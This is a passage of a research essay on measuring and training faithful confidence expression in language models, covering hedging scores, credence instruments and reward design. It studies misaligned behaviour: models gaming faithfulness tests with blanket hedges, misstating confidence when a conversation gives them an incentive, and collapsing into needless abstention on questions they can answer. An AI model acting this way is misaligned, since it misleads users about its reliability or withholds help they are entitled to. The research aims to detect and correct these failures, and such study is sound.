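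The fifth step prevents confident models from scoring well without ever hedging. A model that always sounded certain would have an average faithfulness equal to its average confidence, which might be 0.95. Giving each band equal weight lowers its score to 0.5, which Yona and colleagues use as the baseline for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

That baseline is too low for some kinds of wording. A model that conveyed a confidence of 0.5 in every answer would be off by 0.25 on average across the bands, so its cMFG would be 0.75. A model that chose its decisiveness uniformly at random from 0 to 1 would score about 0.67. A score of 0.7 alone therefore doesn't show that a model hedges more when it is less sure.

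### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Yona and colleagues (2026). *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of results, from tests of 16 models on ten sets of questions. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded almost certain even when their answers were inconsistent. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped, and the best prompt for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. But the models still didn't hedge in the right places. Across the question sets and prompts, only two of the 16 showed a statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence.

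The same study provides evidence that reporting one's own confidence is different from matching that confidence to one's accuracy. The researchers applied three methods meant to improve this match in models. Temperature scaling left cMFG roughly unchanged or improved it in most cases, but the other two methods reduced it sharply. On one set of trivia questions, one of them lowered GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13, and the other lowered it to 0.21.

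Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used a revised score, cMFG*, that averages only over the range of confidence a model shows. When prompted to reflect on their own confidence, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini-3-Flash 0.66 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70. Two much smaller models, fine-tuned to express uncertainty faithfully, scored between 0.82 and 0.84, whether they stated their confidence in numbers or in words. Only the fine-tuned models beat the 0.75 that a model could score by always using the same well-chosen hedge.

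Models can also understate their confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It compares an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B with one trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, the training cut average decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while one estimate of the model's internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained model wrote more hesitantly and corrected itself more often. Its faithfulness score (cMFG*) fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Scores varied with the method of estimating confidence, so comparisons between models may not hold if researchers used different methods.

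### Do models use hedges consistently?

These scores judge a hedge by how people would read it. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, such as saying "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. Users could learn to interpret these hedges, much as they learn that a particular friend's "maybe" means yes.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for private vocabularies of this kind in 13 models. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge, and used the average to predict its confidence in new sentences. Depending on the model, the predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different dataset. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned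 how GPT-5 uses "probably" in answers about history might therefore misread it in answers about mathematics.

Most models' hedges ranked in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with "no hedge" included as an option and 0.27 without it. Whether a model hedges seems to carry more information than which hedge it uses.

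Part of the difficulty is turning a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose from seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when given the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. Giving the models the most likely value directly, so that they didn't have to work it out from samples, did not solve the problem.

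A speaker who thinks "probably" means "just possibly" misinforms people without being insincere. Marsili suggests excluding such speakers by requiring that a liar meet the insincerity condition knowingly. A gap between a model's confidence and its wording is therefore evidence of a fault in communication, but only sometimes of dishonesty. A developer may want to correct the fault in either case, but should be careful about calling it lying.

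### How large a gap is dishonest?

Marsili requires a "significant" gap but gives no number. Liu and Cohan call a response relatively unfaithful if its faithfulness is below 0.75, which corresponds to an average gap of more than 0.25. Their threshold is a convention, and Krauss's question about the $100 theft applies to it too.

A fixed limit on the gap between stated probability and credence also does not account for where on the scale the gap falls. Someone who states a probability of 0.6 when her credence is 0.5 implies a 40% chance of error when she thinks it is 50%. Someone who states 0.99 when her credence is 0.89 implies a 1% chance when she thinks it is 11%. The gap is 0.1 in both cases, but the second speaker understates the chance of error by a factor of eleven, which could matter a great deal if the claim is about a drug's safety.

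Any threshold also has to allow for measurement error, including error in judging how confident a sentence sounds. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five human ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept only ratings close to those of the most careful participants, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. When GPT-5 rated the remaining sentences using the decisiveness prompt from the 2024 study, its typical error was about 17 points. A small model that the researchers trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7. Both figures probably understate the error in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the sentences on which people disagreed most.

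Estimating a confidence of 0.6 from 20 resampled answers adds a typical sampling error of about 0.11. If this error is independent of the judge's error, the estimated gap for a single sentence has a typical error of about 0.2 with GPT-5 as the judge. A developer could be reasonably sure that a gap was real only if it exceeded about 0.4. The gap of 0.3 for the plain reply about the train is too small to meet that threshold.

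Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the random error, though not a judge's consistent bias. Reporting the average size of the gaps therefore seems better than labeling individual sentences dishonest. Researchers should also report overstatement and understatement separately, since cMFG combines them and people don't regard them as equally bad.

### Hedging everything

A model could try to satisfy the standard by attaching the same caution to every answer, and it would pass the crudest tests. In one test from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an AI auditor searches for subjects on which a model states contested claims without qualification. A program counts the hedging words in each response and classifies it as unhedged only if there are none, so a single "possibly" might be enough to pass.

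cMFG is harder to satisfy because it compares each hedge with the model's confidence, but a model that always conveys 0.5 confidence can still score 0.75. A developer should compare a model's score with the best score that any constant hedge would achieve, and also check whether decisiveness rises with confidence from one answer to the next, which it never does with a constant hedge.

Checking calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. If the assistant whose credences are split evenly between 0.6 and 0.99 said "I'm about 80% sure" every time, its stated confidence would be well calibrated. But it would overstate its confidence by 0.2 in half of its answers and understate it by 0.19 in the rest.

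A standing disclaimer, such as "This assistant can make mistakes", has the same weakness. If it appears outside the response, a judge that reads only the response won't see it. If it appears in every response, it may make all the claims sound less decisive, but it does so regardless of the assistant's credence in each one. It is true of the assistant in general and gives no information about the train.

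Penalising overstatement more heavily than understatement, in line with Marsili's view of commitment, could encourage blanket hedging. Suppose a developer makes the penalty for overstatement three times as large. A model that has no uncertainty about its own credence still minimises its penalty by expressing that credence. But a model that is unsure of its credence minimises its expected penalty by expressing a level that it estimates its credence has a 75% chance of exceeding. It would then sound less confident than it probably is, and the gap would grow with its uncertainty about its credence.

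### "The last train probably leaves at 23:40"

The table compares five ways of giving the traveller the same information when the assistant's credence is 0.6. It assumes the traveller starts at 0.5 and adopts the confidence the wording conveys, using Marsili's illustrative values for the hedges and 0.9 for the plain assertion. It calculates the expected damage with the Brier score.

| Wording | Confidence expressed | Gap from 0.6 | Expected damage |
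|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly leaves" | 1 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| "leaves" | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.08 |
| "probably leaves" | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| "is 60% likely to leave" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.01 |
| "perhaps leaves" | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

It would be harsh to call the reply dishonest once it includes "probably". The plain version exceeds the gap of 0.25 that Liu and Cohan allow, but adding the word halves the gap and brings it within that limit. It also removes most of the expected damage. The remaining damage depends on how the traveller understands "probably". If she takes it to mean anything between 0.5 and 0.7, the assistant expects to help her. If she takes it to mean only "more likely than not", the statement fits the assistant's credence and is not insincere.

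"Perhaps" has a smaller gap than "probably", but it gives the traveller no new information. A developer who rewarded only small gaps would therefore prefer the less useful answer. The number has the smallest gap and is the most useful, provided that she reads it as the assistant intends.

None of these wordings shows why the assistant is unsure. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that a single degree of confidence isn't enough, because a model may be uncertain for different reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a lack of knowledge, and its hedge should reflect the reason. A traveller who is told "It's normally 23:40, but I haven't checked for engineering work tonight" doesn't get an exact probability, but she learns what to look up before she leaves for the station.

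## Measuring how confident a model is

In the examples so far, the assistant is assumed to have a credence of 0.6 that the last train leaves at 23:40. A real developer would have to estimate that number, and researchers usually do so in one of four ways. They check the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" after a question about the claim, ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or train a *probe*, a small program that takes the model's internal activations as input. These methods often give different results, and researchers disagree about whether any of them measures a credence.

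### The four instruments

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To measure what researchers call P(True), a tester shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" as the next token. The tester doesn't need to sample answers, but this method measures the probability of the word "True" rather than the model's credence, which is the probability it assigns to the claim.

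Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, show how hard it is to infer a model's confidence in a claim from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The model could affirm the claim with "yes" or "absolutely", so the tester has to add up the probabilities of all the words that mean the same thing. Some probability goes to irrelevant words, which the tester has to leave out before rescaling the rest. It is then unclear what to do with "probably" and "unsure", which are relevant but neither affirm nor deny the claim. Rewording the question can also change the result, even if the meaning stays the same.

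Asking for a percentage is easier, and it works when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. But the model samples the number, so the answer may be 60% one time and 90% the next. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce this noise by averaging over the digits the model might have written. If the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to starting its answer with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.74, using the midpoint of each range.

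Averaging doesn't help if the model nearly always gives a high number. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. Of 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The researchers also let the models choose between passing, for no points, and answering, which earned one point if right and lost two if wrong. Answering has a positive expected score at any credence above two-thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

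Some models state more confidence when they are wrong. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, questioned four families of open models about real facts and plausible but made-up ones. The models stated more confidence in correct answers than in incorrect ones only 28% to 36% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Resampling, the method behind the faithfulness scores for hedges, measures confidence without asking the model about it. Keeling and Street point out that the result depends on settings the tester chooses, such as *temperature*, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Suppose there are two possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. The more likely answer would appear 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 55% at a temperature of 2. Another setting restricts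 sampling to the most probable tokens, and with a strict enough limit the model would answer "23:40" every time.

Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no limit on the tokens. They say that even with these settings, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's credence in it. A model that has learned to give its best guess might answer "23:40" every time, even if its credence in that answer is 0.6. A model with a reason to lie might repeat the same lie in all 20 answers.

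A probe estimates a model's confidence from its internal activations rather than from what it says. Researchers typically record these activations as the model processes true and false sentences, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe may instead learn some other property that goes with truth in those sentences, such as being widely believed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the tests included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests training several probes together. If their results differ widely, the model may have no belief about the claim, or the probes may have missed it.

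### When the instruments disagree

Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.086) between their models' stated confidence and a probe's readings. Agreement among resampled answers matched the probe better, partly because the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether a model's answers would disagree.

A single measure can also give the same answer very different scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which is closely related to P(True). They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four sets of questions, the mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so rescaling the scores wouldn't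 fix the problem. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the context determined whether this score or the model's stated percentage seemed better calibrated.

Suppose the four instruments' readings for the train differed in a similar way. The table uses invented readings to apply two of the definitions to the plain reply "The last train leaves at 23:40". The expected damage is for the traveller whose credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

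| Instrument | Reading | Comparative insincerity condition | Expected epistemic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.90 | not a lie | −0.16 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | not a lie | −0.02 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.60 | not a lie | 0.08 |
| Probe | 0.45 | lie | 0.20 |

An instrument that predicts well whether a model's answers are correct isn't necessarily a good measure of the model's credence. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had three of these readings, agreement had the best Brier score (0.147), followed by the probe (0.152) and stated confidence (0.171). But if a model is badly overconfident, an instrument that measured its credence perfectly would get a poor Brier score. Developers who only want to know when to distrust an answer can ignore this difference, but it matters when testing for honesty.

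### Do models have credences?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, often because they want the models to be honest. A model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated speaker, so these researchers need to know the model's own confidence. A credence in this literal sense is an internal state that helps cause behaviour. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. The success of probes shows that activations carry information about truth, but they could do so without the model having any degree of confidence in a claim. Even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may be generally inaccurate.

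Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition based on token probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent (*a*) and all those that dissent (*d*), and define its credence as

*a* / (*a* + *d*).

If the assistant gives assenting answers a probability of 0.48 and dissenting ones 0.32, its credence is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6. Keeling and Street reject this kind of rescaling because it ignores answers like "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out expressions of certainty and doubt. They think such expressions ought to match the speaker's credence, but treat that as a separate question from what her credence is. This makes sense for testing honesty, because saying "I'm certain" would otherwise raise a model's measured credence.

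However, the definition covers only "revealed" belief, and Hofweber and colleagues say it won't work for a model that has learned to lie. They also doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs at all, because beliefs are supposed to be true, while such a model's internal states are supposed only to help it predict text. They think later training for truthfulness can turn some of those states into beliefs.

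Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model instead, and give four criteria that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. If it represents credences, it should do well on a proper scoring rule.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the laws of probability and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
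- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, including ones where they don't know the right answers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as a belief, in deciding what to write.

No single criterion is enough. A measure that tracked what most Westerners believe would be accurate on many test sentences and fairly coherent, but it wouldn't track what the model itself believes.

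Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four using probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little exact coherence, but treats departures from coherence as something to study rather than as proof that models have no beliefs.

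Moderate coherence may be enough to justify saying that a model has beliefs, but it makes a cut-off hard to apply. Suppose a probe gives 0.6 to "The last train leaves at 23:40" and 0.55 to its negation. The second figure implies a credence of 0.45 in the original claim, so whether the reply is a lie under the comparative condition depends on which sentence the tester uses. She could average 0.6 and 0.45 to get 0.525, but should also report the gap of 0.15 between them.

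The best evidence that models use their confidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option not to answer. Low confidence strongly predicted abstention. They then altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they boosted the confidence signal and more when they suppressed it. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even alongside token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state, which may not reduce to one number.

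In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number per case is enough to predict what a model does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions with specified costs. They inferred a single degree of belief from some outputs and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and allowing two numbers per case did not detectably improve them. A single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones.

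This makes it reasonable to speak of credences in strong models, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. It also suggests that the poor results for stated percentages in small models may not carry over to larger ones. But the experiment was not designed to make a model misreport its confidence. Smolin and Wilder also used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the inferred belief. If a model consistently skewed its stated probabilities, the inferred belief would shift with them, and only a mismatch with the model's bets and decisions would reveal the skew.

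Even an accurate credence doesn't show how far new observations would move it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that models making the same prediction can differ in this respect. An assistant might have a credence of 0.6 because it has seen one doubtful timetable, or because it has records of hundreds of nights and the 23:40 ran on 60% of them. A new notice should change its credence much more easily in the first case, but every definition that uses only *c* treats the two cases alike.

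If different ways of measuring confidence don't track one underlying state, a gap between what a model says and its measured credence is weak evidence of dishonesty. The model may have misreported its confidence, or it may have no settled confidence to report, so different questions produce different numbers. In the second case, there may be no fact about whether it thinks the claim more likely false than true, and neither Marsili's condition nor Krauss's would settle whether it was dishonest. A developer could still penalise the inconsistency, or use the proposed standard of negligent falsehoods, which doesn't require knowing what the system believed.

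### Sampling error near a cut-off

Even if agreement among answers measured credence perfectly, a small sample could put it on the wrong side of a line. Suppose the assistant's true rate of agreement with a claim is 0.55, so asserting the claim isn't a lie under the comparative condition. A tester samples 20 answers and calls the assertion a lie if fewer than ten agree. The probability of this is

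Σ (from *k* = 0 to 9) C(20, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(20 − *k*) ≈ 0.25,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from 20. The test would therefore report a lie about a quarter of the time. A model that made 1,000 such assertions would appear to have told about 250 lies when it had told none.

The opposite error is also common. If the true rate is 0.45, the assertion is a lie, but the tester misses it 41% of the time because at least ten of 20 answers agree with the assertion. The risk of error falls quickly as the true rate moves away from 0.5. At 0.6, as in the train example, the tester wrongly reports a lie about 13% of the time, and at 0.9 this happens less than once in a million tests.

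Sampling more answers reduces the error slowly, and it can't correct a distortion caused by the temperature setting. At a true rate of 0.55, the chance of a false accusation is still about 13% with 100 answers, and getting it below 5% takes roughly 250. The best-guess standard has a similar problem when two answers have close probabilities. If the assistant gives platform 1 with probability 0.4 and platform 2 with probability 0.3, platform 2 will come up more often than platform 1 in about a quarter of samples of 20 answers.

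### When to measure

A model's credence can change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

Suppose the assistant remembers the engineering work in half its runs and ends with a credence of 0.3, but forgets it in the other half and ends with 0.9. A measurement averaged over the runs would give 0.6. If the assistant says "23:40" after reaching 0.3, it is lying under the comparative condition, but the average would not show this. A tester judging a particular assertion should therefore measure the credence after the reasoning that led to it. She should also measure it before the model answers, because Kim and Kang found that stated confidence tends to favour a model's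 own wrong answers.

The conversation may also give the model an incentive to mislead, which would affect the measurement. For example, a railway company might tell the assistant to reassure customers who are thinking of taking a taxi. If a tester then asks in the same conversation how sure the assistant is about the train, it may overstate its confidence to her as well. The tester wants an *elicited belief*, which is what the model says or shows about a claim when it has no incentive to misstate it. Kumaran and colleagues took a similar precaution by measuring confidence before introducing the option to abstain.

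Asking in a separate conversation creates a different problem. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models can temporarily update their beliefs based on what they read in a conversation. If the traveller has pasted in tonight's engineering notice, a model that hasn't seen it may have a different credence. The tester should copy the notice into the new conversation and leave out the company's instruction. She can't always separate evidence from incentive this way, since a message like "The 23:40 has never been cancelled, so reassure people" contains both.

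The incentive may also have biased the model's reasoning, which raises the same difficulty. Including that reasoning when measuring the model's credence could bias the result, but omitting it could measure a credence the model no longer held after reasoning. It seems best to measure credence both with and without the reasoning and treat a large difference as a reason for caution. A probe can measure credence from activations in the original conversation without asking the model anything, but only if the probe remains accurate in conversations of that kind.

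### How to report a credence

Readers need more than "0.6" to judge an estimate of a model's confidence. A fuller report would read "0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.78, based on 12 of 20 answers at a temperature of 1, in a separate conversation containing the same evidence, after reasoning and before the answer." It should also include the exact wording of the question, since Kim and Kang found that most of the shift in their scores came from changes to the instruction.

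The interval here is calculated with Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. It contains both 0.5, the threshold for the comparative condition, and 0.7, the midpoint for the traveller. The tester should therefore leave the reply unclassified under both definitions. If 120 of 200 answers agreed, the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.67. She could then say that the reply was not a lie under the comparative condition but did have positive expected damage.

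This interval covers only random variation from sampling. Estimates from other methods, and from questions about the negation, belong beside it as separate figures. Averaging 0.90 from a stated percentage with 0.45 from a probe would give about 0.68, which neither method supports, and would hide their disagreement.

### Which instrument suits which definition

The definitions need different information about a model, so the same instrument won't suit all of them.

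| Definition or standard | What the tester needs to know | Most suitable instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Belief requirement | Whether the model clearly rejects the claim | P(True) for the claim and its negation, with a probe as a check |
| Comparative insincerity condition | Whether the credence is below 0.5 | P(True) for the claim and its negation |
| Worse-off requirement | The credence itself, and its effect on the listener | Stated percentage from a capable model, checked against its bets and decisions |
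| Best-guess standard | Which answer the model thinks most probable | The most common answer among many samples |
| Faithful hedges and numbers | A credence measured separately from the statement | Agreement among resampled answers |
| Knowledge norm | Whether the model has good enough grounds | None of the four; the tester must examine its evidence |

P(True) suits the comparative condition because the tester only has to compare a claim with its negation, and reading a probability adds no sampling error. A stated percentage is useful for calculating expected damage, but it can't be used to judge itself. If the assistant says "60% likely", asking it again how sure it is only tests whether it repeats the same answer.

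All of these methods except the probe depend on the model's answers, so they are reliable only when the tester has removed any incentive for the model to mislead. When the tester can't do that, the probe is the natural check, provided researchers have shown that it works on similar material.

The worse-off requirement needs the most precision, because any change in the credence changes the expected damage. With 20 samples, the interval from 0.39 to 0.78 means the expected damage to the traveller could be anywhere from 0.25 to −0.06. The best-guess standard needs only the ranking of the answers. If 12 of 20 samples give "23:40" and no other time appears more than four times, a tester can be fairly confident that "23:40" is the assistant's best guess.

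## Turning each definition into a training target

Estimating a model's credence requires sampling it repeatedly or examining its activations, and doing this for every answer in training takes a lot of computation. Developers more often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. They set the reward by comparing each answer with a known correct one. They can still build a definition of dishonesty into this reward, because the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining to answer.

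### A penalty for each cut-off

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *λ* points. A model with credence *c* in its answer expects to earn *c* − *λ*(1 − *c*), which is positive when *c* is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold *t*, the developer sets *λ* to *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected reward for answering is then

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

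*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests of language models use this rule and state the threshold in the instructions, as some school examinations do. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

Each definition that sets a threshold for the speaker's credence corresponds to a value of *t*. The table shows how the rule applies to the plain reply "The last train leaves at 23:40" when the assistant's credence is 0.6.

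| Definition or standard | Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected reward at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess standard | 0 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Belief requirement (believes it false at 0.1 or below) | 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.56 |
| Carson's strong condition ("probably" means 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.47 |
| Comparative insincerity condition | 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 |
| Carson's weak condition (belief starts at 0.75) | 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
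| Carson's weak condition (belief starts at 0.9) | 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

The traditional definition is a very weak training target. One right answer offsets nine wrong ones, so a model trained on this definition would guess at almost everything.

A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, which nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is therefore training it to the best-guess standard, even if no one chose that standard.

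Like the comparative condition, the rule favours vague answers unless the grader requires a precise one. In the platform example, at a threshold of 0.5, the assistant's expected score is −0.2 for "platform 1" and +0.4 for "platform 1 or 2".

Norms of assertion call for a threshold that varies with the stakes. The penalty *λ* can represent how bad a wrong answer is relative to how good a right one is. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for help with homework and 100 for medical diagnosis, which give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99. If missing the last train is three times as bad for a traveller as a right answer is good, the threshold is 0.75, and the assistant should not give its plain reply when its confidence is 0.6.

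Kalai and colleagues doubt that anyone could set penalties this way for general tests, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would rather state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one, because a model can adapt to a stated threshold, but no single model does best at every threshold when the threshold is hidden.

No confidence threshold reproduces the knowledge norm, because in the lottery case the friend who knows only the odds is more confident than the newspaper reader who knows the result. To train for knowledge, a developer would have to reward the assistant for looking up tonight's timetable as well as for giving the right answer.

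### Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold

Wu and colleagues tried early on to train one model for all thresholds. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and used the rewards above, but the model's error rate was about the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

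Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. After the division, each right answer counts for +0.58 and each wrong one for −1.73. These values are the same whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from them. The size of the penalty still has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

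He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the training. They multiplied all the rewards for a question by a power of 1 − *t*, which shrinks them without moving the break-even point. They raised the power gradually from 0 to 1 to give the model a strong signal early in training and a stable one later.

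They trained two models from the Qwen3 family on 30,000 questions, half of them in mathematics and half requiring facts from several documents. For the smaller model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight sets of test questions. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. In a finer test on competition mathematics, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

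The model clearly responded to the threshold, but 81% is below the highest threshold of 90%. It did worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts, of which it could answer only about 5%. Its accuracy there fell short of the threshold by an average of 0.38. If all its answers had been wrong, the average shortfall would have been 0.45.

A model can meet an average accuracy target and still make many assertions below the confidence threshold. A well-calibrated assistant that gives half its answers with credence 0.6 and half with credence 0.99 is right about 80% of the time, which meets a target of 75% accuracy. But at a threshold of 0.75, the answers with credence 0.6 have a negative expected reward.

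*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this averaging into the reward. The developer sets a maximum error rate, and the method finds the confidence threshold that lets the model answer the most questions without exceeding that rate. The model then earns rewards for assigning right answers a confidence above the threshold and wrong answers a confidence below it. With a maximum error rate of 25%, the assistant could go on making plain assertions at 0.6 confidence, because its answers at 0.99 keep the overall rate within the limit. The method may suit a company that cares about its overall error rate, but it doesn't enforce a definition of dishonesty that applies to each assertion.

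### Needless abstention

Refusing every question scores 0, which beats answering every question if the wrong answers lose more points in total than the right ones gain. Che, Yuan and colleagues (*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, 2026) showed how quickly a model can drift towards refusing everything. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering them all would lose points. The first word of each response committed the model to answering or refusing.

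On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. But when forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000.

Their explanation is that a model uses many of the same parameters to decide whether to answer different questions, so penalties on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones. Training usually includes a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull and the reward signal both shrink towards zero as the probability of answering does, so the model gets stuck. A larger model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained only once, also collapsed within ten steps, but it began to recover after more than 6,000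 steps and ended with an average probability of 0.65 of answering the easy questions.

Needless abstention looks like success on the usual charts, because the average reward climbs from a negative number towards 0 and the number of wrong answers falls. It shows up only when the developer forces the model to answer the questions it refused and the model answers many of them correctly.

In their experiments, He and colleagues saw no such collapse. They drew thresholds from between 0 and 0.9 and gave one question in ten a threshold of 0, where answering never loses points. This may have protected their models, since Che and colleagues prove collapse only for cases where answering every question earns a negative average reward. Training only on difficult questions at a strict threshold would carry a greater risk of collapse.

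### Rewarding a stated probability

A developer can avoid the problem by having the model answer every question and state its confidence, so that others can decide which answers to use. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, *q*. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

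If the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in 23:40, it expects 0.36 points for giving that time and saying "60%", but only 0.27 for saying "90%". If its second choice is 23:10, with a credence of 0.3, it expects 0.09 points for giving that time and saying "30%". For any given answer, stating the real credence *c* maximises the expected reward, which is then *c*². This is highest for the most probable answer, so the assistant does best by giving its best guess and stating its real credence in it.

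Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the developer used only the Brier score, an honest "23:40, 60%" would have an expected reward of −0.24. The assistant could get a reward of 0 by naming a time at which it was sure no train left and stating a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score has this fault even when the developer adds a point for being right, because the honest answer then has an expected reward of −0.07, while the answer with a confidence of 0 still gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works with the Brier score, and that a suitably weighted version works with any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

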